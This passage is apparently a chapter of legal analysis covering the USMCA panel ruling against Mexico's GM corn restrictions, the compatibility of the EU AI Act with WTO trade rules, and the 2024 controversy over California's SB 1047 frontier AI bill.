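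Article 9.6.8 also requires a government to take international guidance into account when it carries out the assessment. Codex therefore had two roles in the case. Mexico was free to reject a Codex standard as too lenient, but it still had to consider how Codex advises governments to assess a risk. In paragraph 185 the panel turned to that advice, which follows the four steps the European Commission had adopted in 2000. For GM corn in tortillas, the steps would be roughly as follows:

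1. Hazard identification: name the protein or residue in the corn that could harm people.
2. Hazard characterisation: establish what harm it does and at what dose.
3. Exposure assessment: estimate how much of it Mexicans consume, including the people who eat the most tortillas, after the corn has been soaked, cooked and ground.
4. Risk characterisation: combine these findings into a conclusion about how likely and how serious the harm is, with the uncertainties stated.

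Codex's general guidance also calls on governments to choose their experts openly, for their competence and independence, and normally to publish their names. The experts should use realistic estimates of exposure, consider groups at special risk, document their assumptions, and record minority opinions. A government can meet these requirements and still reach a cautious conclusion, and the attention to groups at special risk would have suited Mexico's argument about diet.

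Mexico offered the panel two main documents in place of an assessment: a 2020 dossier of research on glyphosate and GM crops, gathered by the government's science council, and a database of scientific publications. In paragraph 195 the panel described the database as a collection of materials "without any analysis of their contents". The database did not list the experts who had compiled it, identify and characterise particular hazards, or estimate anyone's exposure to them.

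The lack of an exposure estimate was especially damaging because Mexico's best argument was that its people were more exposed. Mexicans do eat far more corn than Americans, and foreign assessments might not have allowed for this. Mexico could have multiplied the amount of a given protein that remains in a cooked tortilla by the number of tortillas that heavy consumers eat, then compared the result with the doses in feeding studies. Even an inconclusive comparison would have shown what information was missing.

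The documents also contained nothing about Mexico's earlier approvals, as the panel noted in paragraphs 195 and 196. Under a biosafety law of 2005 and regulations of 2008, Mexico's health regulator had assessed dozens of GM corn varieties and authorised them for food. The decree ordered officials to revoke authorisations of this kind. To reverse these decisions, Mexico needed to explain what its regulator had overlooked or what scientists had since discovered. The WTO's biotech panel had wanted a similar explanation from Austria, which disagreed with assessments by the EU's committee. Mexico had an even stronger reason to provide one because it was departing from its own assessments.

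Mexico also breached a procedural rule. Article 9.6.7 requires a government to document its risk assessment and its choice of measures, and to let the other USMCA countries comment. The panel found in paragraph 200 that Mexico had not done so. The SPS Agreement already requires governments to notify the WTO of many draft health rules and to accept comments on them, but the USMCA extends the right to comment to the risk assessment.

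This requirement would have helped Mexico, even though it can look like a formality and gives foreign exporters a chance to influence domestic health policy. For example, the United States raised its objection to the study of farm workers in the middle of a lawsuit, when Mexico could only defend what it had already done. If the United States had objected during a consultation, Mexico could have answered with better evidence, or dropped the study and relied on something else.

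### Already proved, or still uncertain

Mexico also relied on precaution. The panel quotes it in paragraph 222 as saying that it "should not be forced" to allow GM corn in tortillas and "wait for" evidence of long-term harm.

In paragraphs 222 to 227 of its report, the panel rejected Mexico's precautionary argument. It considered precaution relevant only to the ban on GM corn in food, because Mexico had made the argument about direct consumption. It also noted that the 2023 decree did not mention the precautionary principle or describe the ban as provisional or temporary. The panel had asked Mexico why the decree left the principle out, and the exchange appears in the Government of Mexico's *Mexico's Responses* (2024). The outcome was consistent with the first hormone ruling, under which prudence can affect how much evidence is enough but cannot replace a risk assessment.

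The USMCA has its own provision for provisional measures, modelled on Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement. The main difference is that the USMCA expressly requires the government to complete a risk assessment within a reasonable time, while Article 5.7 only requires it to seek the information needed for one.

Mexico invoked this provision for its animal feed plan in case the panel decided that the plan was an SPS measure. The panel said that nothing in the decree suggested the plan was temporary and that Mexico had offered no other evidence that it was (para. 118). It added that the precautionary principle had no bearing on that question (para. 119).

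Mexico had made its zero-risk policy harder to defend by arguing both that scientists had demonstrated the dangers of GM corn and that it should not have to wait for them to do so. A provisional measure requires that the evidence be insufficient for a risk assessment. If the dangers were established, the evidence should have been sufficient, and Mexico had to produce an assessment. In the first hormone case, the EU had avoided this contradiction by not relying on Article 5.7, but it then had to defend its ban with studies that did not support it.

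In a careful defence, Mexico could have argued that laboratory studies had identified certain hazards, but that nobody had studied their effects on people who eat as much corn as Mexicans do. The second hormone ruling supports this argument, because under it a country that chooses stricter protection may need research that an international standard did not require. Mexico would then have had to call the ban provisional in the decree, identify the missing research, and set a review date, much as the EU had done in its 1998 ban on virginiamycin.

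Even so, the defence might have failed. The United States would have cited Mexico's earlier approvals as proof that an assessment was possible, as the complainants in the biotech case cited the EU committee's opinions on T25 maize. Mexico would have had to show that its regulators had not considered high corn consumption when they granted those approvals, or had relied on too little evidence about it.

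### Native corn and indigenous rights

Mexico had a further defence that the EU had lacked. The panel accepted in paragraph 102 that a measure that breached the USMCA's food safety rules might still be lawful under the treaty's general exceptions. Mexico relied on the exceptions for public morals, the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, and legal obligations to indigenous peoples.

The panel rejected all three, largely for the same reason. Native corn can also cross with conventional hybrids, which farmers in Mexico plant and the decree did not restrict. In paragraph 303, the panel found that Mexico had not shown that genes from GM corn were worse for native varieties or more disruptive than genes from these hybrids. It made the same point about the communities' traditions and livelihoods in paragraph 295.

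This demand was fair because, if the aim is to keep native varieties as they are, a gene that makes the plant shorter or changes its grain is unwelcome whether it comes from a laboratory or a conventional breeder. Mexico could have answered that inserted genes come from other species, or that many farmers object to them on cultural grounds regardless of their biological effects. But Treat, who supports Mexico's policy, acknowledges that Mexico gave the panel no clear response.

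The panel was more generous about indigenous rights in principle. It accepted in paragraph 326 that Mexico could take measures to protect native corn to the extent that Mexico itself considered this linked to its obligations to indigenous peoples. Treat reads this as accepting that each government defines the rights that the exception protects. The panel still ruled against the decree, observing in paragraph 328 that it applied only to a type of corn that came from abroad and ignored gene flow from other non-native corn.

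Mexico's restrictions on GM corn also did not fit the danger to native varieties very well. Corn that has become dough cannot grow, so the ban on GM corn in tortillas protected native crops only indirectly, by reducing the amount of whole grain that traders moved around the country. In 2004 an environmental commission set up by the three North American governments recommended a more direct remedy, which was for Mexico to have imported GM grain milled so that no one could plant it. Milling would have added costs, but Mexico could have kept buying American corn for feed.

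### How much followed from the missing assessment

The panel found that Mexico had breached seven provisions of the USMCA, six of them in the food safety chapter. The lack of a risk assessment contributed to all six of those findings. The panel reasoned that without an assessment, there was no evidence that Mexico had based the measures on relevant scientific principles (para. 202). It also reasoned that Mexico could not have limited the measures to what was necessary, because only an assessment could show "what kind of tailoring would be necessary" (para. 220). It used similar reasoning to find the measures more restrictive of trade than required (para. 236).

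The treaty has separate obligations on risk assessment, scientific principles, necessity and trade restriction, and the last three do not mention risk assessment. A government might rely on sound scientific principles without writing a formal assessment, or write an excellent assessment and then adopt an excessive measure. The panel derived one breach from another, which made the risk assessment more important than it is in the text. The panel also allowed Mexico to choose zero risk only if it had a risk assessment to support that choice, which could be seen as limiting a right that the treaty gives without conditions.

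The reply is strongest for scientific principles. WTO panels draw a similar inference. In the biotech case, failing to assess the risk as required implied a breach of the duty to have sufficient scientific evidence. The panel in Mexico's case also did not really restrict Mexico's right to choose its level of protection. A government may aim for zero risk under WTO law too, but it must still establish that some risk exists.

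The panel's reasoning on trade restriction is harder to defend. At the WTO, the complaining country has to identify a less restrictive alternative, which is difficult against a zero-risk policy. If the lack of an assessment is enough to prove the breach, the complaining country may not have to do so. The panel could answer that Mexico had given it nothing to compare an alternative with. That explains why the panel could not approve the measures, but it could instead have declined to make a finding, as the Appellate Body did on necessity in the first hormone case.

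Mexico would have lost the case even without this reasoning, because it had breached its duty to assess the risk. The reasoning matters more for a government whose risk assessment is flawed, because a complainant may now argue that the flaw also proves the measure unscientific, unnecessary and too restrictive.

The panel accepted that Mexico was addressing "genuine concerns in good faith" and suggested that it do so through an appropriate risk assessment, measures based on scientific principles and talks with the other two countries, according to Export Compliance Daily. Treat sees a narrow way forward for Mexico because the panel never called a zero-risk goal unjustified. But besides conducting a new assessment, Mexico would have had to explain why it treated GM corn differently from conventional hybrids, and match its restrictions to the dangers the assessment found.

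### Repeal and the new constitutional rule

Mexico had 45 days to comply. If the two governments could not agree on a solution, the United States could suspend trade benefits of equivalent effect, according to the Wilson Center's *United States Awaits USMCA Dispute Panel Report on Mexico's Genetically Engineered Corn*. The penalty would have been hard to calculate because Mexico's imports had grown while the decree was in force.

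On 6 February 2025 Mexico announced that it would withdraw both its ban on GM corn for human consumption and its instruction to phase out its use in feed and other products. Treat links the decision to the enormous trade pressure Mexico was then under. Three days earlier, President Trump had postponed a 25 per cent tariff on Mexican goods by a month. The EU had accepted retaliation rather than lift its hormone ban, but Mexico sends most of its exports to the United States and had far more to lose.

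The dispute also raised questions for the USMCA's joint review, which the treaty scheduled for July 2026. Treat wanted the governments to use the review to clarify two provisions. The first was the exception for indigenous rights. The legal scholar Jane Kelsey had suggested that the treaty spell out what a panel may examine when a country invokes it. The second was the rule on "nullification or impairment", which lets a country complain that another has defeated the benefits it expected from the treaty, even if the other country broke no specific rule. The United States had made such a claim against Mexico, and the panel discussed it at length but did not rule on it. Treat feared that if a later panel accepted the argument, a government could lose a case even though one of the exceptions covered its policy.

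Mexico meanwhile moved its ban on planting into its constitution. An amendment published on 17 March 2025 declares corn an element of national identity and requires farmers to grow it free of genetic modification that crosses natural barriers to reproduction, such as the insertion of foreign genes. The change made little practical difference to farmers because a Mexican judge had already suspended commercial planting of GM corn in 2013, as a precaution while the courts heard a lawsuit by farmers and campaigners. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension in 2021.

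The amendment requires an evaluation of every use of GM corn other than planting, to protect biosafety, health and Mexico's "biocultural heritage". It does not ban imports for food or feed. The evaluation could give Mexico the kind of assessment the panel found missing in 2024, this time before it decides on a restriction.

The ban on planting affects American seed companies more than grain exporters, and no trade panel has ruled on it. Putting the ban in the constitution would not protect it, because a country cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. Mexico would have a better scientific case than it had for banning GM corn in tortillas, because GM corn planted in Mexico can pollinate native corn nearby. It would still have to assess how likely this is and what damage it would cause. It would also face the panel's question about hybrids again, because the amendment lets farmers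 plant conventional hybrids beside native corn.

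## The EU AI Act under world trade rules

In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, the first comprehensive and binding law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others. The SPS Agreement would not normally apply to the Act, because the agreement covers risks from pests, diseases and harmful substances in food, not harms such as software unfairly rejecting job applicants. The biotech panel read "pest" broadly, but a pest still had to be a living thing. Even a rule meant to stop AI from helping someone make a pathogen would probably fall outside the agreement, because the danger would come from what a person did with information.

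The EU would therefore avoid the requirement that Austria and Mexico failed to meet, because the other WTO treaties do not require a formal risk assessment. A challenge would rely instead on the TBT Agreement, which covers technical rules for products outside the SPS Agreement, or on GATS, the treaty on trade in services. Under both, a tribunal can ask whether a restriction is necessary, and a government needs some evidence to show that it is.

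### What the Act requires, and from when

The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, contained four bans. The final Act has more, as *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes. For example, legislators added bans on software that infers employees' emotions and on indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Some bans are narrower than they sound. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the ban on predicting crime applies only if a practice meets all three conditions in the Commission's guidelines. Police may still use software to support an officer's assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime.

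The Act treats other uses as "high-risk", including sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness and marking exams. The company that sells such a system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, document how it works, let people oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. Before the sale, the company must also check that the system conforms to the Act. The trade scholar Marta Soprana's thesis, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the Commission's early estimate of the cost was €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4 per cent.

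A third set of duties covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Their makers must generally write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models pose "systemic risk", meaning that their failure or misuse could do harm on a large scale. These makers must test their models, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if a company used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model. The company can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

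The EU amended the Act in July 2026:

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and exams | 2 December 2027 |
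| Duties for high-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review reported that month the new dates for the high-risk duties, which were originally set for August 2026 and August 2027. The Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready and because European industry and the US government had complained about the burden.

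### Good or service

The TBT Agreement covers goods, so it clearly applies to rules about AI in a toy or a lift. A country can challenge such a rule as a "technical regulation" if the rule applies to an identifiable product, sets out characteristics of that product, and is mandatory. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) argues that the AI Act meets this test.

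There is some doubt about whether the Act meets the condition about characteristics, because many of the high-risk duties concern how a company builds a system, such as how it selects training data. In a 2014 case about an EU ban on seal products, the Appellate Body held that a rule about production meets this condition only if it is sufficiently connected to the product's characteristics. Training data largely determine what an AI system does, so the connection seems close enough. A later panel, ruling on EU biofuel policy, read the condition more broadly. It treated being "renewable" as a characteristic of a fuel, although palm oil diesel is physically the same whether or not it counts as renewable.

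A model that people reach over the internet is harder to classify. Suppose a Californian company runs a model on its own servers and a firm in Lyon pays to use it. Only data crosses the border, so this looks like a service. The classification is less clear if the French firm downloads the model as a file and runs it on its own computers, or buys a robot that uses the Californian servers as it works. WTO members have never agreed on whether software delivered electronically is a good or a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that a general "goods" label is legally and strategically untenable, and analyses generative AI as a service.

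Despite this doubt, the EU notified its draft Act to the WTO's TBT Committee in 2021 and included AI that is not part of any physical product. The notification does not resolve the doubt, because a government may notify a rule out of caution. Lachmann (2025) reports in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* that China once told the committee it had notified a regulation only "to show good will". A complaining country could also invoke both treaties, since the Appellate Body has accepted that one measure can affect trade in goods and in services.

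If GATS applies, the next question is which service the AI provides. The treaty's strictest duties, on market access and on treating foreign suppliers as well as local ones, bind a country only in the sectors it has listed. Most governments drew up their lists in the early 1990s. A system that marks school exams could be a computer service or an education service, and Soprana shows how much the classification might matter. Most EU countries fully opened secondary education to suppliers abroad, but Cyprus, Finland, Malta and Sweden made no such commitment. If marking counts as education, the same rule in the AI Act might put Italy in breach but not Finland.

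### The two necessity tests

Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement forbids technical regulations that are "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective". Tribunals consider several things when they apply it:

- **Legitimate objective.** The article mentions national security, health, safety, the environment and the prevention of deceptive practices. These are only examples, so the EU could add fundamental rights.
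- **Contribution.** The tribunal examines how far the rule achieves its objective. It need not achieve it completely.
- **Restrictiveness.** The tribunal examines how much the rule limits trade.
- **Risks of non-fulfilment.** The tribunal considers what would happen if the government did not achieve its objective, and how serious that would be. The article directs it to the available scientific and technical information, among other things.
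- **Alternatives.** As under the SPS Agreement, the complaining country normally has to name a less restrictive measure that would work as well.

Science is therefore one consideration among several, and the word "available" means that a government may act on the science it has. The complaining country has to prove its case. A government without a written assessment does not automatically lose, but it may struggle to answer good evidence from the other side.

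The TBT Agreement has no counterpart to the SPS Agreement's Article 5.7 on provisional measures. But under its Article 2.3, a government may not keep a technical regulation if the circumstances that led to it have changed and a less restrictive rule would now be enough. This resembles the duty to review a provisional ban, but it also applies to permanent rules.

Under GATS, the defending government has more to prove. Once the complaining country has shown a breach, the defending government must justify it under Article XIV, which covers measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or life and health, and measures necessary to enforce other lawful rules, including those on privacy and safety. It must also show that it does not apply the measure as arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or as a disguised restriction on trade. Soprana observed in 2022 that no government had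 yet satisfied this last condition in a GATS dispute.

GATS also has a security exception, Article XIV *bis*, which lets a government take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. It covers three situations: nuclear materials, supplying a military establishment, and war or another emergency in international relations. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel interpreted the matching exception for goods and held that a tribunal may check whether such a situation exists. The government then has wide discretion, but it must act in good faith and its measure must be a plausible way to protect the interest it names. Soprana thinks it unlikely that a panel would accept international competition over AI as an emergency. The exception also fits the AI Act poorly because the Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes.

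### Asbestos and gambling

France banned asbestos from 1997. Canada, which mined it, objected that France had not quantified the danger from modern products such as asbestos cement, and proposed "controlled use" instead of a ban. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001) the Appellate Body held that a government may describe a health risk qualitatively, without putting a figure on it. As in the first hormone case, it let the government rely on a minority opinion from a qualified source. It rejected controlled use because France wanted to halt the spread of asbestos disease, and the evidence suggested that precautions often failed, especially among builders and people repairing their own homes.

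The Appellate Body decided the asbestos case under the general health exception for trade in goods, and did not rule on Canada's claims under the TBT Agreement. Its reasoning should still help the EU with harms that are hard to count, such as unfair treatment by hiring software. It gives less support to a government that fears a harm nobody has yet observed, because scientists had known for decades that asbestos causes cancer, and the dispute was about how well people could control the risk.

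In *US–Gambling* (2005), Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against offering bets across state or national borders, which kept its internet casinos out. The United States had unintentionally included gambling in its GATS commitments. The Appellate Body treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero, which breached the duty to give market access. The United States argued that the laws protected public morals and public order. It relied largely on congressional reports and official testimony that remote gambling encouraged money laundering, fraud, addiction and betting by children. This evidence fell well short of a risk assessment, but the Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary. The United States did not have to disprove every possible alternative, only those that Antigua raised.

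The United States had good enough evidence of danger, but it lost because of an exception for horse racing. Another federal law appeared to let American companies take bets on races remotely, and the United States had not shown that its ban applied equally to them and to foreign companies.

### Tobacco and palm oil

The evidence in *Australia–Tobacco Plain Packaging* was closer to what a government might have about AI. Since December 2012 Australia has required companies to sell cigarettes in drab brown packs without logos. Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Indonesia complained that plain packaging did not reduce smoking. Before the law took effect, researchers had shown people mock packs and asked how attractive they found them. The complainants replied that such studies measured opinions and intentions, and that nobody had shown that people would smoke less. Smoking fell after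 the law took effect, but Australia had enlarged its health warnings at the same time and was also raising tobacco taxes. Economists for the two sides disagreed about what had caused the fall.

In 2018 the panel found that plain packaging, in combination with Australia's other measures, contributed to less smoking. It did not require Australia to isolate the effect of the packs, and it found the research credible as a whole despite weaknesses in some studies. The complainants suggested higher taxes and a higher minimum age for buying tobacco, but the panel thought these would add to plain packaging and could not replace it. The Appellate Body criticised part of that comparison in 2020 but upheld the result. The EU could use similar reasoning to defend overlapping duties, such as testing a model and reporting incidents. But Australia had the advantage that nobody disputed the harm from smoking,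 only the effect of the remedy.

In the palm oil cases, the EU had to defend its account of the harm itself. EU law counts biofuels towards its renewable energy targets. If farmers switch existing fields from food to fuel crops, other farmers may clear forest to grow the missing food, which releases carbon. Researchers cannot observe this chain of events directly, so they estimate it with models and data on where crops have expanded. The EU decided to phase out support for fuels from a crop if, among other conditions, more than 10 per cent of the crop's expansion since 2008 had been onto carbon-rich land. The Commission put the figure at 8 per cent for soybeans and 45 per cent for palm oil, which was the only crop to fail the test.

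Malaysia and Indonesia complained under several agreements, including the TBT Agreement. In the Malaysian case, the panel accepted in 2024 that the EU could act on a risk of this kind, and rejected the claim under Article 2.2. But it found that the EU had discriminated unjustifiably against palm oil. The EU had missed its regulation's June 2021 deadline for reviewing its data, and it had badly designed and run the scheme that let individual producers prove their palm oil was low-risk. According to the EEAS, the Commission adopted its review report on 20 January 2026, and its consultation on updating the rules with the new data closed four weeks later.

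### The bans and the meaning of "like"

Trade lawyers have paid particular attention to the Act's bans. Soprana finds that they could conflict with both the TBT Agreement and GATS, and Fang's *The Legality of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act under GATS Rules* also uses them as its test case. Soprana's first concern is market access. If a ban keeps out an entire service in a sector the EU has promised to open, a tribunal could treat it as a zero quota, as in the gambling case. A zero quota breaches the market access rule even if it also applies to European companies.

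Her other concern is discrimination, which depends on whether two products or services are "like" each other. A European employer may not use software to infer from job applicants' faces whether they are nervous, but may pay a consultant to judge the same thing in person. If the two services count as like, and foreign companies supply most of the software, the ban disadvantages foreign suppliers. Tribunals usually compare what products do, what they are made of and how customers see them. The ruling in *EC–Asbestos* added that a danger to health can make otherwise similar products unlike. The EU could say that software is different because it can be used to judge millions of people in the same way and cannot give reasons as a consultant can. WTO case law offers little guidance on whether those differences would make the services unlike.

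The AI Act's ban on police use of real-time facial recognition in public places may fall outside GATS entirely. In her thesis, Soprana argues that this use is a service supplied in the exercise of governmental authority, which the treaty excludes. Her argument is convincing for the police themselves, but the company that sells them the system is a commercial supplier, so the EU might have to rely on a separate exclusion for government purchases.

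The EU could best defend most of the bans on grounds of public morals or privacy. Tribunals let governments define public morals largely according to their own values, so the EU could cite its Charter of Fundamental Rights and the debates in Parliament. It would not need a laboratory study to show that Europeans object to a score from one part of a person's life being used in another. Value judgements did little to help Austria defend its ban on T25 maize, but they would be central to the EU's defence of these bans.

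The EU would still have to show that each ban serves its stated purpose, and vague wording would make this harder. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls the banned practices poorly defined. A company that cannot tell whether its advertising software counts as "manipulative" may withdraw it to be safe, and the ban then restricts more trade than its purpose requires. The Commission's guidelines reduce this problem but do not bind the courts. The Act's exceptions should damage the EU's defence less than exceptions did in the gambling case. For instance, the exception that allows emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons does not favour European suppliers.

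### Access to source code

Many recent trade agreements forbid governments from demanding a program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, as a condition of its sale. Companies wanted these clauses because they feared that officials would pass their code to local competitors. But the AI Act lets authorities see the source code of a high-risk system if they give reasons, need the code to check that the system complies with the Act, and other ways of testing it have proved insufficient. The Commission can also request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

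Whether this breaks a particular clause depends on the clause's exceptions. The USMCA's clause protects algorithms as well as code but lets a regulator demand both for a specific investigation or inspection. The EU's own agreements include exceptions for purposes such as checking conformity. A request about a single system would fit these exceptions well, but a rule requiring every developer to hand over its code in advance would not. No trade agreement between the EU and the United States contains such a clause, and the negotiators of a proposed WTO agreement on electronic commerce dropped the subject after the US government withdrew its support. The clauses would therefore matter more in a dispute with a country such as Japan.

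The source code clauses also fit modern AI poorly. A model's abilities depend mainly on its weights, which are billions of numbers produced by training rather than instructions someone wrote. A regulator who asks to examine the weights might therefore not be asking for source code. Companies could reply that weights are more valuable than code and deserve at least as much protection, but most of the clauses do not mention weights.

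The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), a resolution without legal force, calls for future digital trade agreements to preserve the access that regulators need to enforce the Act. It also calls for independent researchers and civil society to have access to source code and algorithms. This second demand would be much harder to reconcile with existing clauses, because their exceptions are mostly for public authorities. Clauses about AI itself impose few limits. In *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) counted five trade agreements with such clauses, and most of the clauses encourage cooperation.

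### China's objections in the TBT Committee

Governments can question each other's draft rules in the TBT Committee without starting a dispute. China raised eight points about the AI Act there in March 2022, including requests to narrow the definition of AI and remove officials' access to source code. Later it questioned the conformity checks and the size of the fines. The EU answered that its definition was close to one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and neutral enough to cover future technology. It said that officials had to submit a reasoned request for access to code and that the fines were modelled on those in its data protection law.

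China eventually dropped its request about the definition. Lachmann does not think the discussion had much effect, although the WTO presents such discussions as a way to defuse trade tensions. The EU explained its draft without taking up China's suggestions, and the definition in the final Act remained broad. He finds the same pattern in other digital disputes, where both sides often repeated earlier statements, especially when a measure was politically important to the government defending it. By mid-2025, governments had raised 47 concerns in the committee about the digital features of products. Sixteen were about EU measures, and China had raised 14 of those.

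The 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. Legislators added one later, so China's first objections did not address the rules that now matter most to the largest AI companies.

By the end of 2025, no government had taken a digital concern of this kind to a formal dispute. Lachmann suggests that governments may hesitate to have a policy declared illegal when they might want to use it themselves. That could well apply to China, which has its own rules for AI. Another reason is the weakness of the appeal system. The EU and China both belong to an arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals in place of the Appellate Body, which has no members, so a Chinese complaint could end in a binding ruling. The United States does not belong to the arrangement, so if the EU lost to it before a panel, the EU could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body. EEAS confirms that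 the EU appealed in this way in November 2025, in a dispute with Indonesia over stainless steel, although it said the EU had offered Indonesia arbitration.

### The easiest and hardest parts to defend

The EU should find it easiest to defend the duties for AI in products such as lifts and toys. Their objective is physical safety, the TBT Agreement clearly applies, and governments have long required manufacturers to test such products. The testing duties for general-purpose models are also fairly secure under Article 2.2, even though the evidence about the models' dangers is less settled, because they leave the models on the market and produce information about those dangers. A complaining country would have to name a less trade-restrictive measure that revealed as much. Voluntary testing would restrict trade less, but companies could skip it when it was inconvenient.

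The high-risk duties are easier to challenge now that the EU has postponed them. An opponent could say that a government that waits another 16 months to regulate hiring software cannot think the risks of non-fulfilment are very serious. The EU can fairly answer that enforcing the duties before the technical standards existed would have restricted trade more. That answer will become less convincing if the EU keeps postponing the duties.

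The Act also gives local firms some help. Each member state must set up a "regulatory sandbox", where companies try out AI under official supervision, by 2 August 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Small companies with a registered office or branch in the EU get priority access. A foreign firm can open a branch, so this advantage is smaller than the exception for American horse racing appeared to be. But a complainant could cite it as less favourable treatment of foreign suppliers, and the EU would have to explain why a supervisor cannot work with a small company that has no office or branch there.

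The threshold of 10²⁵ operations has the same weakness as the palm oil rules. It applies to companies of every nationality, but most of the models above it come from American and Chinese companies. The number of operations is also only an indirect sign of danger, because it measures how much computation went into a model rather than what the model can do. An opponent could propose testing capabilities directly and applying the extra duties only to models that prove dangerous.

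The EU can give good reasons for its computation threshold. Before training a model, a company knows roughly how much computation it will use, so it can prepare, but nobody can test the model until it exists. Testing every model to find the dangerous ones would also burden many small developers whose models fall below the threshold. The threshold is probably defensible under Article 2.2 as a first filter, and the palm oil ruling shows that a tribunal may accept a numerical line based on estimates.

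The greater danger is that the EU will not keep the threshold up to date. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold will gradually pick out the wrong models. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect better algorithms and hardware, but sets no regular date for doing so. It does require an annual review of the bans and the list of high-risk uses, and *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a Portuguese government notice, records that the Commission published such a report in June 2026. The Commission would be wise to review the threshold every year too, and to publish the evidence.

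The Commission should take equal care over companies' right to rebut the presumption that their AI models pose systemic risk. Palm oil producers had a similar right to show that their own crop was low-risk, and faults in that procedure were part of the reason the EU lost the palm oil dispute. If the Commission rejected rebuttals without examining the particular model, an exporting country could make the same complaint about AI.

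## How opponents have attacked AI rules since 2024

In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, after critics argued that it lacked a scientific basis. A year later he signed a milder law that mainly requires disclosure. Since 2025 the US government has listed the EU's AI Act as a trade barrier, though it has aimed its tariff threats at other European digital laws. No government has yet brought a formal trade case against another country's AI rules.

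### The argument over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down the electric grid, and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

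Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, raised the main scientific objections in a letter of 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or help people make weapons. She wrote that the bill largely ignored discrimination and misinformation, for which there was ample evidence. She also objected that the bill based its liability rules on tests of whether a model could cause critical harm, which nobody had standardised. As a warning, she mentioned that Meta had withheld new AI systems from Europe because of Europe's "precautionary rules".

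Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered four days later that the developers themselves acknowledged these risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected advanced models to soon be able to create new pathogens. A federal agency had already drafted guidance on testing, and Wiener argued that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never legislate. The bill mostly required tests that the largest companies had already promised to run.

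Lofgren's demand for demonstrable risk was stricter than the SPS Agreement's test for food, under which a government may act on the potential for harm. Wiener had evidence of a hazard, but much of it was predictions about models that did not yet exist, and he had no estimate of how likely anyone was to misuse them. Lofgren's objection about testing was stronger, because a company cannot reliably obey a rule if nobody knows how to measure compliance. But requiring companies to test their models was a way to get the evidence she found missing.

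Other opponents were more concerned about how the bill would affect research and industry. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, called it "overly and arbitrarily restrictive", according to CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of a business group that also opposed the bill. She feared that companies would stop publishing models that students and academics could study. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry.

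### The governor's demand for evidence

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". But he insisted that any California law be based on "empirical evidence and science". He also wanted an analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

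Newsom also criticised the bill's threshold. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough. He called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

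Newsom's two complaints about the threshold are compatible if the law should regulate dangerous uses instead of large models, as the EU does with hiring software. That approach works less well for a danger such as help with weapons, because the developer may not know who is using the model or why. Newsom did not say how much evidence would have satisfied him, but he commissioned the analysis he wanted. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he had asked Li and others to work on it.

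### The expert report

The group published its findings in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). It took no position on any bill but rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. It also accepted simulations, comparisons with earlier technologies and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. The group pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. This comparison makes AI research look more reliable than it is, because physicists understand nuclear explosions well, while the group itself described the science of testing AI as immature.

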